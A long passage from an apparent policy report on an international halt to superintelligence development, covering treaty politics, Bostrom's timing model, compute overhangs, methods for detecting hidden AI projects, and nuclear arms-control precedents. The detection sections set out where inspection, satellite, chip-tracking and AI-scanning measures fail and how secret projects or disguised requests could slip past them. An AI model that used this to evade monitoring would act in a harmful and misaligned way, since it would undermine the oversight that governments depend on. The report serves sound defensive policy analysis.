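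They expect nearly all states to join a coalition led by the two superpowers, some out of fear of superintelligence and others in return for security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The rest would face export controls and sanctions. The coalition could work without most countries, but it would need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The chip industry is so concentrated that if those three joined, a country outside the coalition could get very few new advanced chips, and its old ones would gradually wear out.

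Smuggling would weaken the agreement, though perhaps not enough to defeat it. Russia has kept obtaining Western chips through intermediaries despite the sanctions imposed since 2022. Ten thousand smuggled H100s could perform 10^26 operations, five times what was used to train GPT-4, in about 290 days. The leading companies have very probably already trained models with that much computation without producing a superintelligence, so the coalition could tolerate smuggling on that scale for now. It could not do so after several years of algorithmic progress. This is another reason to ban research, but those outside the coalition would be free to ignore the ban.

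There is also a legal difficulty, because under international law a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The draft obliges its members only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders, so they could comply without acting themselves. Sanctions are usually lawful, but military action requires either a valid claim of self-defence or authorisation from the UN Security Council, where Russia, Britain and France have vetoes as well as the United States and China. If the outsider were Russia or India, the coalition would also be threatening a nuclear power.

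Many governments might also resent two countries deciding how much AI everyone else may have, after using the technology to enrich their own companies. Miotti's treaty partly addresses this by requiring members to work on sharing the benefits of safe AI, and by letting an annual conference of all the parties review the limit. But a conference that large could take years to agree on a change that two governments might settle in a week.

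### Enforcement and authoritarian power

An agreement strong enough to last might give governments dangerous powers. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could make the world more totalitarian. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including central control of AI hardware and tracking of researchers.

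They reply that superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that many of the powers are not new, because the United States already inspects nuclear plants, restricts the publication of some nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. Narrow legal authority and openness about its use could limit abuse.

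Part of this reply assumes that a superintelligence would obey its owners, but the same authors think developers are not on course to build one that would. If they are right, superintelligence would not make anybody a dictator, and the case for accepting the new powers depends on the danger of extinction. The reply is stronger against people who are more optimistic about alignment, since they have more reason to fear what the owners of an obedient superintelligence would do.

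Enforcement would also become more intrusive if the research ban failed. If methods kept improving until an ordinary computer could train a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor ordinary computers or abandon the halt. Scher and colleagues say that such monitoring might be impossible and would certainly be morally undesirable. The ban is meant to avoid it by severely restricting a few people.

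Safeguards would be weakest where courts and newspapers are not independent. The draft protects whistleblowers, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreign inspectors would still take an enormous risk. China would have to set up an agency to enforce the research ban, and outsiders would have little influence over what else that agency did.

### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

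Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse another one when they needed it. If it exempted national security, research would move from companies to armies, which are less open about their work and more interested in destructive uses. A pause meant to be short could also become permanent, so that nobody ever got the benefits of AI. He thinks a strict international ban makes this last danger worse, because AI development could not continue anywhere.

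The draft makes it easier to continue the halt than to end it. Fundamental changes need the agreement of the whole Council, so if either the United States or China decided that superintelligence was now safe to build, the other could keep the ban in place. Either could still withdraw, but then the halt would end in a new race rather than in the single careful project that Scher and colleagues want.

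Bostrom's main concern is the people who die while everyone waits. About 170,000 die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. He considers only people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch it now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfied

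(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below about 97%.

The choice is different if safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. Let *p* be the initial risk, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the present annual death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Bostrom shows that average life expectancy is highest after a wait of

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)] years,

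or with no wait at all if the formula gives zero or less. At that point, another year of waiting would cost as much through ordinary deaths as it would save by making the launch safer. For an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% of its current value each year (*r* ≈ 0.105), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 9.4 years. The risk at launch would then be about 19%.

If the risk fell by only 1% of its value a year, launching immediately would be the best choice under the same model, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would achieve so little. Scher and colleagues also expect slow progress, but conclude that the halt should be long.

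The two sides disagree mainly about what should count. Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations out of his calculation, so his model treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 19% of people, even though the survivors in the second case could still have descendants. Anyone who cares even moderately about those descendants would wait longer. The result also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the formula would give a wait of about 19.5 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

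Bostrom doesn't claim that these models settle what governments should do. If pressed for a practical conclusion, he would have developers move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly, for months or perhaps a few years, before using it at full scale. He thinks researchers would learn far more about safety once they had the system to study and could use it to help them. He also thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time if neither had a clear lead, with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centres were idle.

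Scher and colleagues object to waiting for that moment because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If developers pause too late, governments will have to control who runs the model as well as who trains new ones. Chips will also have spread to more places and be harder to track. Scher and colleagues also doubt that early AGIs could be trusted to do the safety research, or could do it quickly enough. Under their own plan, however, researchers would have to solve alignment for superintelligence by studying much weaker models, and might not be able to tell whether they had succeeded.

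### The jump when a halt ends

A halt in training would not necessarily stop companies from making chips or researchers from improving methods. If that work continues, whoever resumes training can use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. This accumulation is usually called an overhang. Bostrom warns that after such a pause AI could advance explosively, in a world with no experience of the intermediate systems.

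The table shows how large it could become in five years if the stock of chips doubles every year (only an illustration) and methods improve threefold a year (the estimate Scher and colleagues use).

| What continues during the halt | How many times more effective the largest training run becomes |
|---|---|
| Neither chipmaking nor research | 1 |
| Chipmaking | 2^5 = 32 |
| Research | 3^5 = 243 |
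| Both | 32 × 243 = 7,776 |

These figures are probably exaggerated, because researchers who cannot run large experiments would find fewer improvements. Without a halt, AI would also have advanced at least as far during those five years. But a halt could compress several years of change into a few months, leaving less time to notice and correct mistakes.

The research ban in the MIRI draft is meant to stop most of the overhang from building up. The draft also restricts work on more efficient AI chips, but factories could keep making existing ones under supervision. On the table's assumptions, a fully effective research ban would reduce the jump from 7,776-fold to 32-fold. Governments could spread out the remaining increase by raising the training limit a little each year.

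A gradual rise would not help if the research ban failed, because a limit on operations does not stop algorithms from improving. After five years of secret or illegal research at the old pace, a run of 10^24 operations could match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 today. The technical body would have to lower the limit to compensate, which it could do only if it knew how much the algorithms had improved.

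All of this assumes that the halt ends by agreement. If it collapsed in a dispute, nobody would control the pace, and each country would have a strong reason to use all its chips immediately. Leaving would also become more tempting each year, because a country would have more chips to use in its first month outside the agreement.

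## Detecting a forbidden AI project

Governments that agreed to halt AI would need to check that one another's registered data centres do only permitted work, track where newly made chips go, and search for unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspectors' task into these three parts. They expect the first two to stay manageable even if a dangerous project came to need far fewer chips, because inspectors would know where to look, but they expect the search for unregistered chips to fail first.

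The table lists the main methods and how far each had got by 2026.

| Method | What inspectors could learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where each new chip ends up | Feasible with today's few factories, but no international system exists |
| Satellite images | Where the large data centres are | In use |
| Electricity records | Which sites draw a lot of power day and night | Utilities hold the records, and inspectors would need access |
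| Resident inspectors and cameras | Whether machines are running, and whether anyone moves them | Routine at nuclear plants, but not at data centres |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | What the staff know | Ready to use |
| Power sensors beside the chips | Whether a chip is training a model or running one | Early experiments |
| Repeating part of the declared work | Whether the owner described it truthfully | Proposed, with technical problems unsolved |
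| Taps on network cables | What data enters and leaves | Proposed, with a design on paper |
| Records kept by the chip itself | What the chip has computed | Some security features exist, but a state could probably defeat them |

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are fairly optimistic. They think states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. But they consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas the MIRI draft would require any cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents to be registered.

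### New chips and smuggled chips

Chips are easiest to track at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, and concludes that governments could probably prevent secret production for years. Inspectors would track each chip through testing, packaging and installation in a registered data centre. Under the MIRI draft, a factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors could not track its output. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, since China is building its own supply chain.

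American export controls show that chips get smuggled when the receiving country doesn't help to stop it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI reached this figure by blending two estimates:

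- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and news investigations describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or that someone allegedly diverted. Most of these allegations remain unproven. After allowing for false reports and for smuggling that nobody noticed, the estimate is about 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** This multiplies the number of sellers, perhaps 38 to 150 in 2024, by how many chips each handles, perhaps 200 to 12,000 a year. With an allowance for sales that bypass these sellers, it gives about 700,000.

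The two results are close, but each depends on a guess about what investigators missed. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that investigators detected between 10% and 80% of the smuggling. Other estimates are lower but compatible. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. This estimate only partly confirms Epoch's results, because Epoch's second method borrows from the CNAS model.

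Customs records also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China.

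A treaty might do better than this, because the Chinese police would be expected to stop sales of export-controlled chips, which are now legal inside China. The American effort has also been thinly funded. CNAS (2025) notes that the responsible agency's enforcement budget fell in real terms while its duties grew. But the smuggled chips would already be in place when a treaty began. If someone gathered all 660,000 and ran them at 40% of full speed, the chips would perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit for a training run, in about an hour.

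### How much of the existing stock anyone can find

Most of the world's AI chips have a known owner but no publicly known location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the buildings that house them for only 15%. (These counts are probably in H100-equivalents, since ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch total of about 20 million in that unit.) Governments could locate more, because Epoch was looking for very large sites and relied on public information, whereas a government can demand sales records and send the police.

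The 4.5 million chips without a named owner are more worrying. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of them to China as a whole, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

That bound is unreliable because the total is uncertain by about as much. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated its world total by around a million H100-equivalents (*Changelog*, 2026). If inspectors began with a total that might be wrong by 5%, they could not tell whether a discrepancy of that size came from hidden chips or a counting error.

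### Finding a data centre from outside

Ten thousand H100 chips turn 10 megawatts or more of electricity into heat. A data centre that holds them might cover just 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more from satellite images, provided nobody is trying to hide them. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

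The lower limit comes from one study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every one in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed the four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the study doesn't show whether the program could detect sites of that size. Intelligence agencies may do much better than one researcher with public images.

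Pollution can also reveal a site. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure exhaust from the gas turbines that power Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis. Colossus 2 had about 770,000 chips and drew nearly a gigawatt, and its location was already public. The method is promising for checking whether a known site is running, but it has not yet found a secret one.

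Along with satellite images, electricity records would help inspectors decide which sites to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much around the clock, so a large, steady load doesn't prove that a site is training AI. Inspectors could still visit every site on a list of a few thousand. But at 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of ordinary businesses with similar electricity use.

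Satellites can dependably detect only sites much larger than those needed to break the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations. At 40% utilization, 10,000 H100s would reach that limit in about three days, 1,000 in 29 days, and 100 in about ten months.

The draft allows short-notice inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. It caps these at 20 a year in any one country, so foreign inspectors could visit only where they had a specific reason for suspicion. Each country's own authorities would have to do most of the searching. They would have 120 days to register every cluster above sixteen H100-equivalents, although in a timetable given elsewhere, Scher and colleagues expect the smallest clusters to take until the second year.

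### Checking what registered chips are doing

The draft would restrict training new models but allow running finished ones, and people use the same chips for both. Training requires chips to exchange much more data with one another, so inspectors could insist on slower connections that would let the chips run a model but not train a large one. This works with the algorithms of 2025 but might not work with later ones.

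Sensors could also distinguish the two by the electricity a chip uses. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) recorded the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI. Some recordings included undeclared training. The experiment is useful, but inspectors would need the method to work across thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to mislead them.

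Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a network tap on every cable that enters or leaves a data centre. Each tap would compute a short fingerprint of the data passing through, while the owner kept the data itself. If an auditor later asked to see some of the data, the fingerprint would show whether the owner had changed it. The design avoids any processor that both sides would have to trust, because each would suspect the other of tampering. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

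Inspectors could also pick parts of the declared work at random and repeat them on a trusted computer. Suppose, for illustration, that an owner has misdescribed 10% of the work and that a repetition always exposes it. Twenty random checks would then catch the owner with a probability of

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

The repetition is hard to make dependable because somebody might prepare false records that reproduce correctly. Baker and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research.

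If none of these methods was good enough, inspectors could require the owner to switch the chips off and then watch that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on this as the last resort, and it makes registered chips a much smaller problem than hidden ones. Switching chips off would mean losing useful AI services, so better monitoring would mainly let people keep more of the AI they already have.

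### Whistleblowers and interviews

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to be the most effective against secret projects, and neither requires new technology. One model for encouraging whistleblowers is the American programme that pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties collected. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider offering asylum to a whistleblower's family.

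These methods work best against big projects. If each staff member had a 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 300 people would have a 95% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 20 people would have an 18% chance. A state could lower both figures by hiring people it trusted, which is why Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

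Interviews have a similar weakness, because some people lie well. American intelligence agencies routinely use polygraphs, but scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. An interview could still give inspectors a reason to look more closely at someone's computer or workplace.

### What sixteen chips could do

Nobody would have to register or inspect a cluster within the sixteen-chip limit. By this reference's estimate, sixteen H100s at 40% use would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations, where the draft's supervision begins, and about five years to reach 10^24, where its ban applies. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed.

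How long this protection lasts depends on how fast algorithms improve. Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A run of 10^22 operations will match what 10^24 achieves today, a hundredfold saving, after

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*g*) years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. The drafters' threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. A later estimate from Epoch is about sixfold, with wide uncertainty. MIRI has suggested 16-fold to 60-fold for "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls.

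| Yearly fall in compute needed | When 10^22 operations match today's 10^24 | When 10^22 operations match today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Many existing models took more than 10^24 operations to train and have not caused a catastrophe, so the middle column is less alarming than it may look. The last column is closer to what the leading companies use. MIRI's rates might also be too high for a world that had halted AI, since developers catching up could not learn from new work by the leaders.

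Inspectors could respond by lowering the limit on unregistered clusters, but they could not keep doing so for long. If algorithms improved threefold a year, keeping the same protection would mean cutting the limit from sixteen chips to five after one year and to fewer than two after the second. By the third year, governments would have to register even single chips. At sixfold a year, they would have to do so in the second year. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent this.

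### Whether a research ban could hold

Many experiments are too small to detect. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 operations in total, for about half of these innovations. A laboratory with sixteen chips could perform that many operations in under two days without reaching any threshold in the draft.

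But many methods that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations help more at some scales than at others. A researcher would therefore eventually need a large cluster to find out whether an idea improves a frontier model. If inspectors had registered all the large clusters and checked that each run used only approved methods, an unfamiliar method would expose the forbidden research behind it. Scher regards this review as one of the most valuable measures available, although inspectors cannot review runs in a data centre they don't know about.

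The number of people to watch depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in the papers and announcements for six leading models and got 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. A few hundred of these may be critical. In 2025 David Luan, who ran Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions more have basic technical knowledge.

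Even the 70,000 would not be too many for a government to interview. Two hours a year with each of them would take 140,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 80 interviewers. It would be harder to keep the list up to date as students learned the same skills, and to find out who was lying.

A ban might also work without catching many people, since most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a hundredfold saving would take 42 years at 10% of the effort, instead of 4.2. That is probably too optimistic, because the remaining effort could include well-funded state projects, and a tenth of the researchers may make more than a tenth of the discoveries if many researchers now duplicate one another's work.

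AI systems that do research are a bigger threat to the ban, because counting experts is useful only while a project needs them. Scher thinks that once AI can do the research, a secret project will need only chips, and can run as many copies of the AI as those chips support. METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic suggests that companies have already gone some way towards automating research, though people at Anthropic still direct the work.

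Governments would then have to monitor what AIs were working on. Companies already scan conversations for forbidden subjects such as biological weapons, and they could add AI research to the list. Monitoring an AI raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring a person. But scanning would cover only registered chips, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Users might also disguise their requests. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that verification would become harder, and perhaps impossible, if an agreement came after models had improved.

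### Weights that are already public

No government can recall model weights that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. Under the draft, people could keep using these models.

The draft limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 operations, below its limit of 10^24 for a new model, because someone who starts with a finished model gets all its abilities without repeating the original training. But the lower limit would be harder to enforce against a small group. Sixteen H100s at 40% use would take about six months to reach 10^23 operations and five years to reach 10^24.

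Public weights do not defeat a halt on their own, because a downloaded model becomes more capable only through further training or better ways of using it. They become a serious obstacle if the model can do AI research, since anyone with enough unregistered chips could then use it to improve the next one. An agreement would have to keep such a model's weights secret or, if they were already public, control the chips that could run it.

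Scher discusses building chips that block unapproved models. The nearest precedent, copy protection on films and music, has a poor record. Such a design would also do nothing about the chips people already own.

### What gets harder with delay

Algorithmic progress is the fastest-growing obstacle to detection. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed for a given capability falls tenfold every 2.1 years. If they become six times as efficient, it falls tenfold every 1.3 years. A project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, and is therefore very hard to hide, would need 10,000 after one such period and 1,000 after two. By then it would be too small for analysts to find reliably in satellite images. More powerful public models and AI systems that do research would make detection even harder, because a secret project could start from a more capable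 model and employ fewer people.

States may also get better at secrecy. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government data centres probably do not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they recognise how superintelligence could affect their power.

Other obstacles to hiding a project should change little in the next few years. A handful of companies will probably still dominate the supply of advanced chips, so tracking new chips should remain feasible. The largest data centres will remain easy to see. Interviews and rewards for whistleblowers will remain usable, though they will be less effective if projects need fewer staff.

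Waiting could even improve inspection technology, provided someone pays to develop it. The drafters cite a 2024 estimate that chips with monitoring secure enough to deter a rival state would take two to five years to develop. More than a year later, they knew of no significant progress, so they still expected development to take two to five years.

Whether delay raises or lowers the number of untracked chips depends on when tracking starts. AI chips usually last only a few years. If governments began to track every new chip now, the untracked stock would shrink as old chips wore out, even without an agreement to halt anything. Until tracking starts, new chips will keep adding to that stock.

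## Weapons that states agreed to give up

Governments have spent a century trying to catch one another building forbidden weapons, and inspectors of an AI halt would face many of the same problems. Several states that could have built or kept a weapon capable of deciding a war chose not to, which disproves the common argument against any halt that states never give up such a technology. However, none of them was a leading power whose rivals kept the weapon.

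### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer on 14 June in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could endanger the world, and would control uranium from the mine onwards. Countries could still do harmless work, such as making radioactive tracers, under licence. Baruch argued that giving the authority sole control of dangerous work would make inspection easier, because anyone else seen doing such work would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose.

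The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system was working. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the UN Security Council could veto. Baruch thought a country that seized one of the authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto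 it in the Security Council.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that the Baruch Plan had so many problems that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. One problem was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until the end and could back out in between. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the Americans wanted it to give up both before they decided whether to go ahead.

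Inspection was another problem, because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown a likely enemy far more of the Soviet Union than Stalin could accept. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have satisfied both sides.

Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that a deal was possible or desirable. Many American officials thought Soviet industry was backward and short of good uranium, so they expected their monopoly to last for years and had less reason to bargain. Two of their government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first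 bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans.

Public debate focused on the veto. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called Baruch's demand to abolish it "unrealistic". Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto hardly mattered, because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the agreement was the threat of war, and other states could threaten war without a vote.

The failure to put the bomb under international control supports the view that great powers won't give up decisive weapons. But the United States, then the most powerful country, made international control its official policy within a year of first using the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of Hiroshima, the recent experience of a terrible war and the prestige of the scientists who campaigned for control. They also find that much of the support was half-hearted and disappeared once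 a deal would have required real concessions.

### Fewer nuclear states than anyone expected

After 1946, diplomats gradually settled for something less ambitious. President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which both promotes nuclear power and tries to stop countries from misusing it, two aims that sometimes conflict. According to Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, Atoms for Peace trained thousands of scientists from around the world, many of whom later worked on secret weapons programmes at home.

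The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let IAEA inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but had to negotiate towards disarmament.

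The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. An essay republished by the history website Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also refused to join, and some of them had active weapons programmes.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Wellerstein's *Nuclear Proliferation* lists eight states that tested a bomb between 1945 and 2006: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and India, Pakistan and North Korea. Israel, the ninth, has never admitted having any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they did not break it. North Korea is the only country that joined as a non-nuclear state and went on to build a bomb.

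Many more countries have considered nuclear weapons than have built them. Matthijs Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and writes in Verfassungsblog that states abandoned most of them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, finds that 31 countries at least explored the idea and ten acquired usable weapons. One of the ten, South Africa, later gave them up. Two summaries of Bleek's paper differ on whether 16 or 17 of the 31 launched a programme.

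About a third of the countries that explored the bomb got it, but around 60% of those that launched a programme did. Most countries that held back therefore did so early, before their governments had spent much money or created institutions with an interest in continuing.

### Why countries stopped

South Africa is the clearest exception to the rule that states don't give up decisive weapons. It had built six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s, then dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. At the time, the Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, and white rule was about to end. The government no longer had an enemy it might need the bombs to deter.

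Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads in 1991, though Moscow kept control over launching them. Ukraine handed over the last of them in 1996, in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. It is uncertain whether Ukraine could ever have made the warheads usable, but other governments have probably concluded that giving up a weapon is dangerous.

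Some countries stopped developing nuclear weapons because other countries forced them to. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, fled to the United States with evidence of a secret weapons programme. The United States, which Taiwan depended on for its defence, made Taiwan shut down the reactor involved. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on dealings between countries that sell nuclear technology, countries that want to buy it, and countries that try to stop the sales. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union blocked one route to the bomb by preventing suppliers from competing, and that this control may now be weakening.

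Building reactors also turned out to be a less direct path to the bomb than people had feared. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* gives two reasons. A country with a civilian nuclear industry attracts more attention, so others are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme, and it has more to lose from sanctions. Both effects are largely the result of policies that governments adopted because they expected nuclear power to spread the bomb.

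All this weakens the case that restraint was voluntary, because a small country that stops at its protector's insistence has not chosen freely. Neither the United States nor China has a protector that could make it stop. But Japan, Germany and Sweden could have built a bomb decades ago and did not, which contradicts the belief that every country able to build one would do so.

### Limits between the superpowers

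The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons but never gave them up. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s avoided the dispute over inspectors that had troubled Baruch. According to ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War*, each side checked the other mainly by "national technical means", such as its own satellites. This worked because missile silos and bombers are large and hard to hide. World stocks later fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) attributes the 2025 count to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

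The two countries also agreed to limit missile defences, which might have been decisive because a superpower that could shoot down its rival's missiles could attack without fearing retaliation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two defended sites, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

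The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is closer to a halt on superintelligence than nuclear disarmament is, because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a future advantage and kept what they already had. Each feared what the other might do with a working missile defense. Agreement was easier, though, because nobody knew how to build a defense that could stop thousands of warheads, so neither side gave up much in the short term.

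By 2026 this system was in serious trouble. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country up to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Trump wanted a new treaty to include China, whose arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, but China refused.

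In May 2026 the members of the NPT failed to agree on a final statement at their five-yearly review conference, for the third time in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it, and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional dispute also caused the failure of the 2015 and 2022 conferences, and thinks the meetings should not focus on such disputes. The treaty remains in force without a statement. The attacks may do it more lasting damage, because governments can no longer assume that admitting inspectors will protect them from bombing.

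When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that their countries, Britain and France have held such a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. No negotiations on new limits had begun. A treaty on AI would need agreement from the same governments, and what it covered would be harder to count than warheads.

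### Germ weapons and a treaty without inspectors

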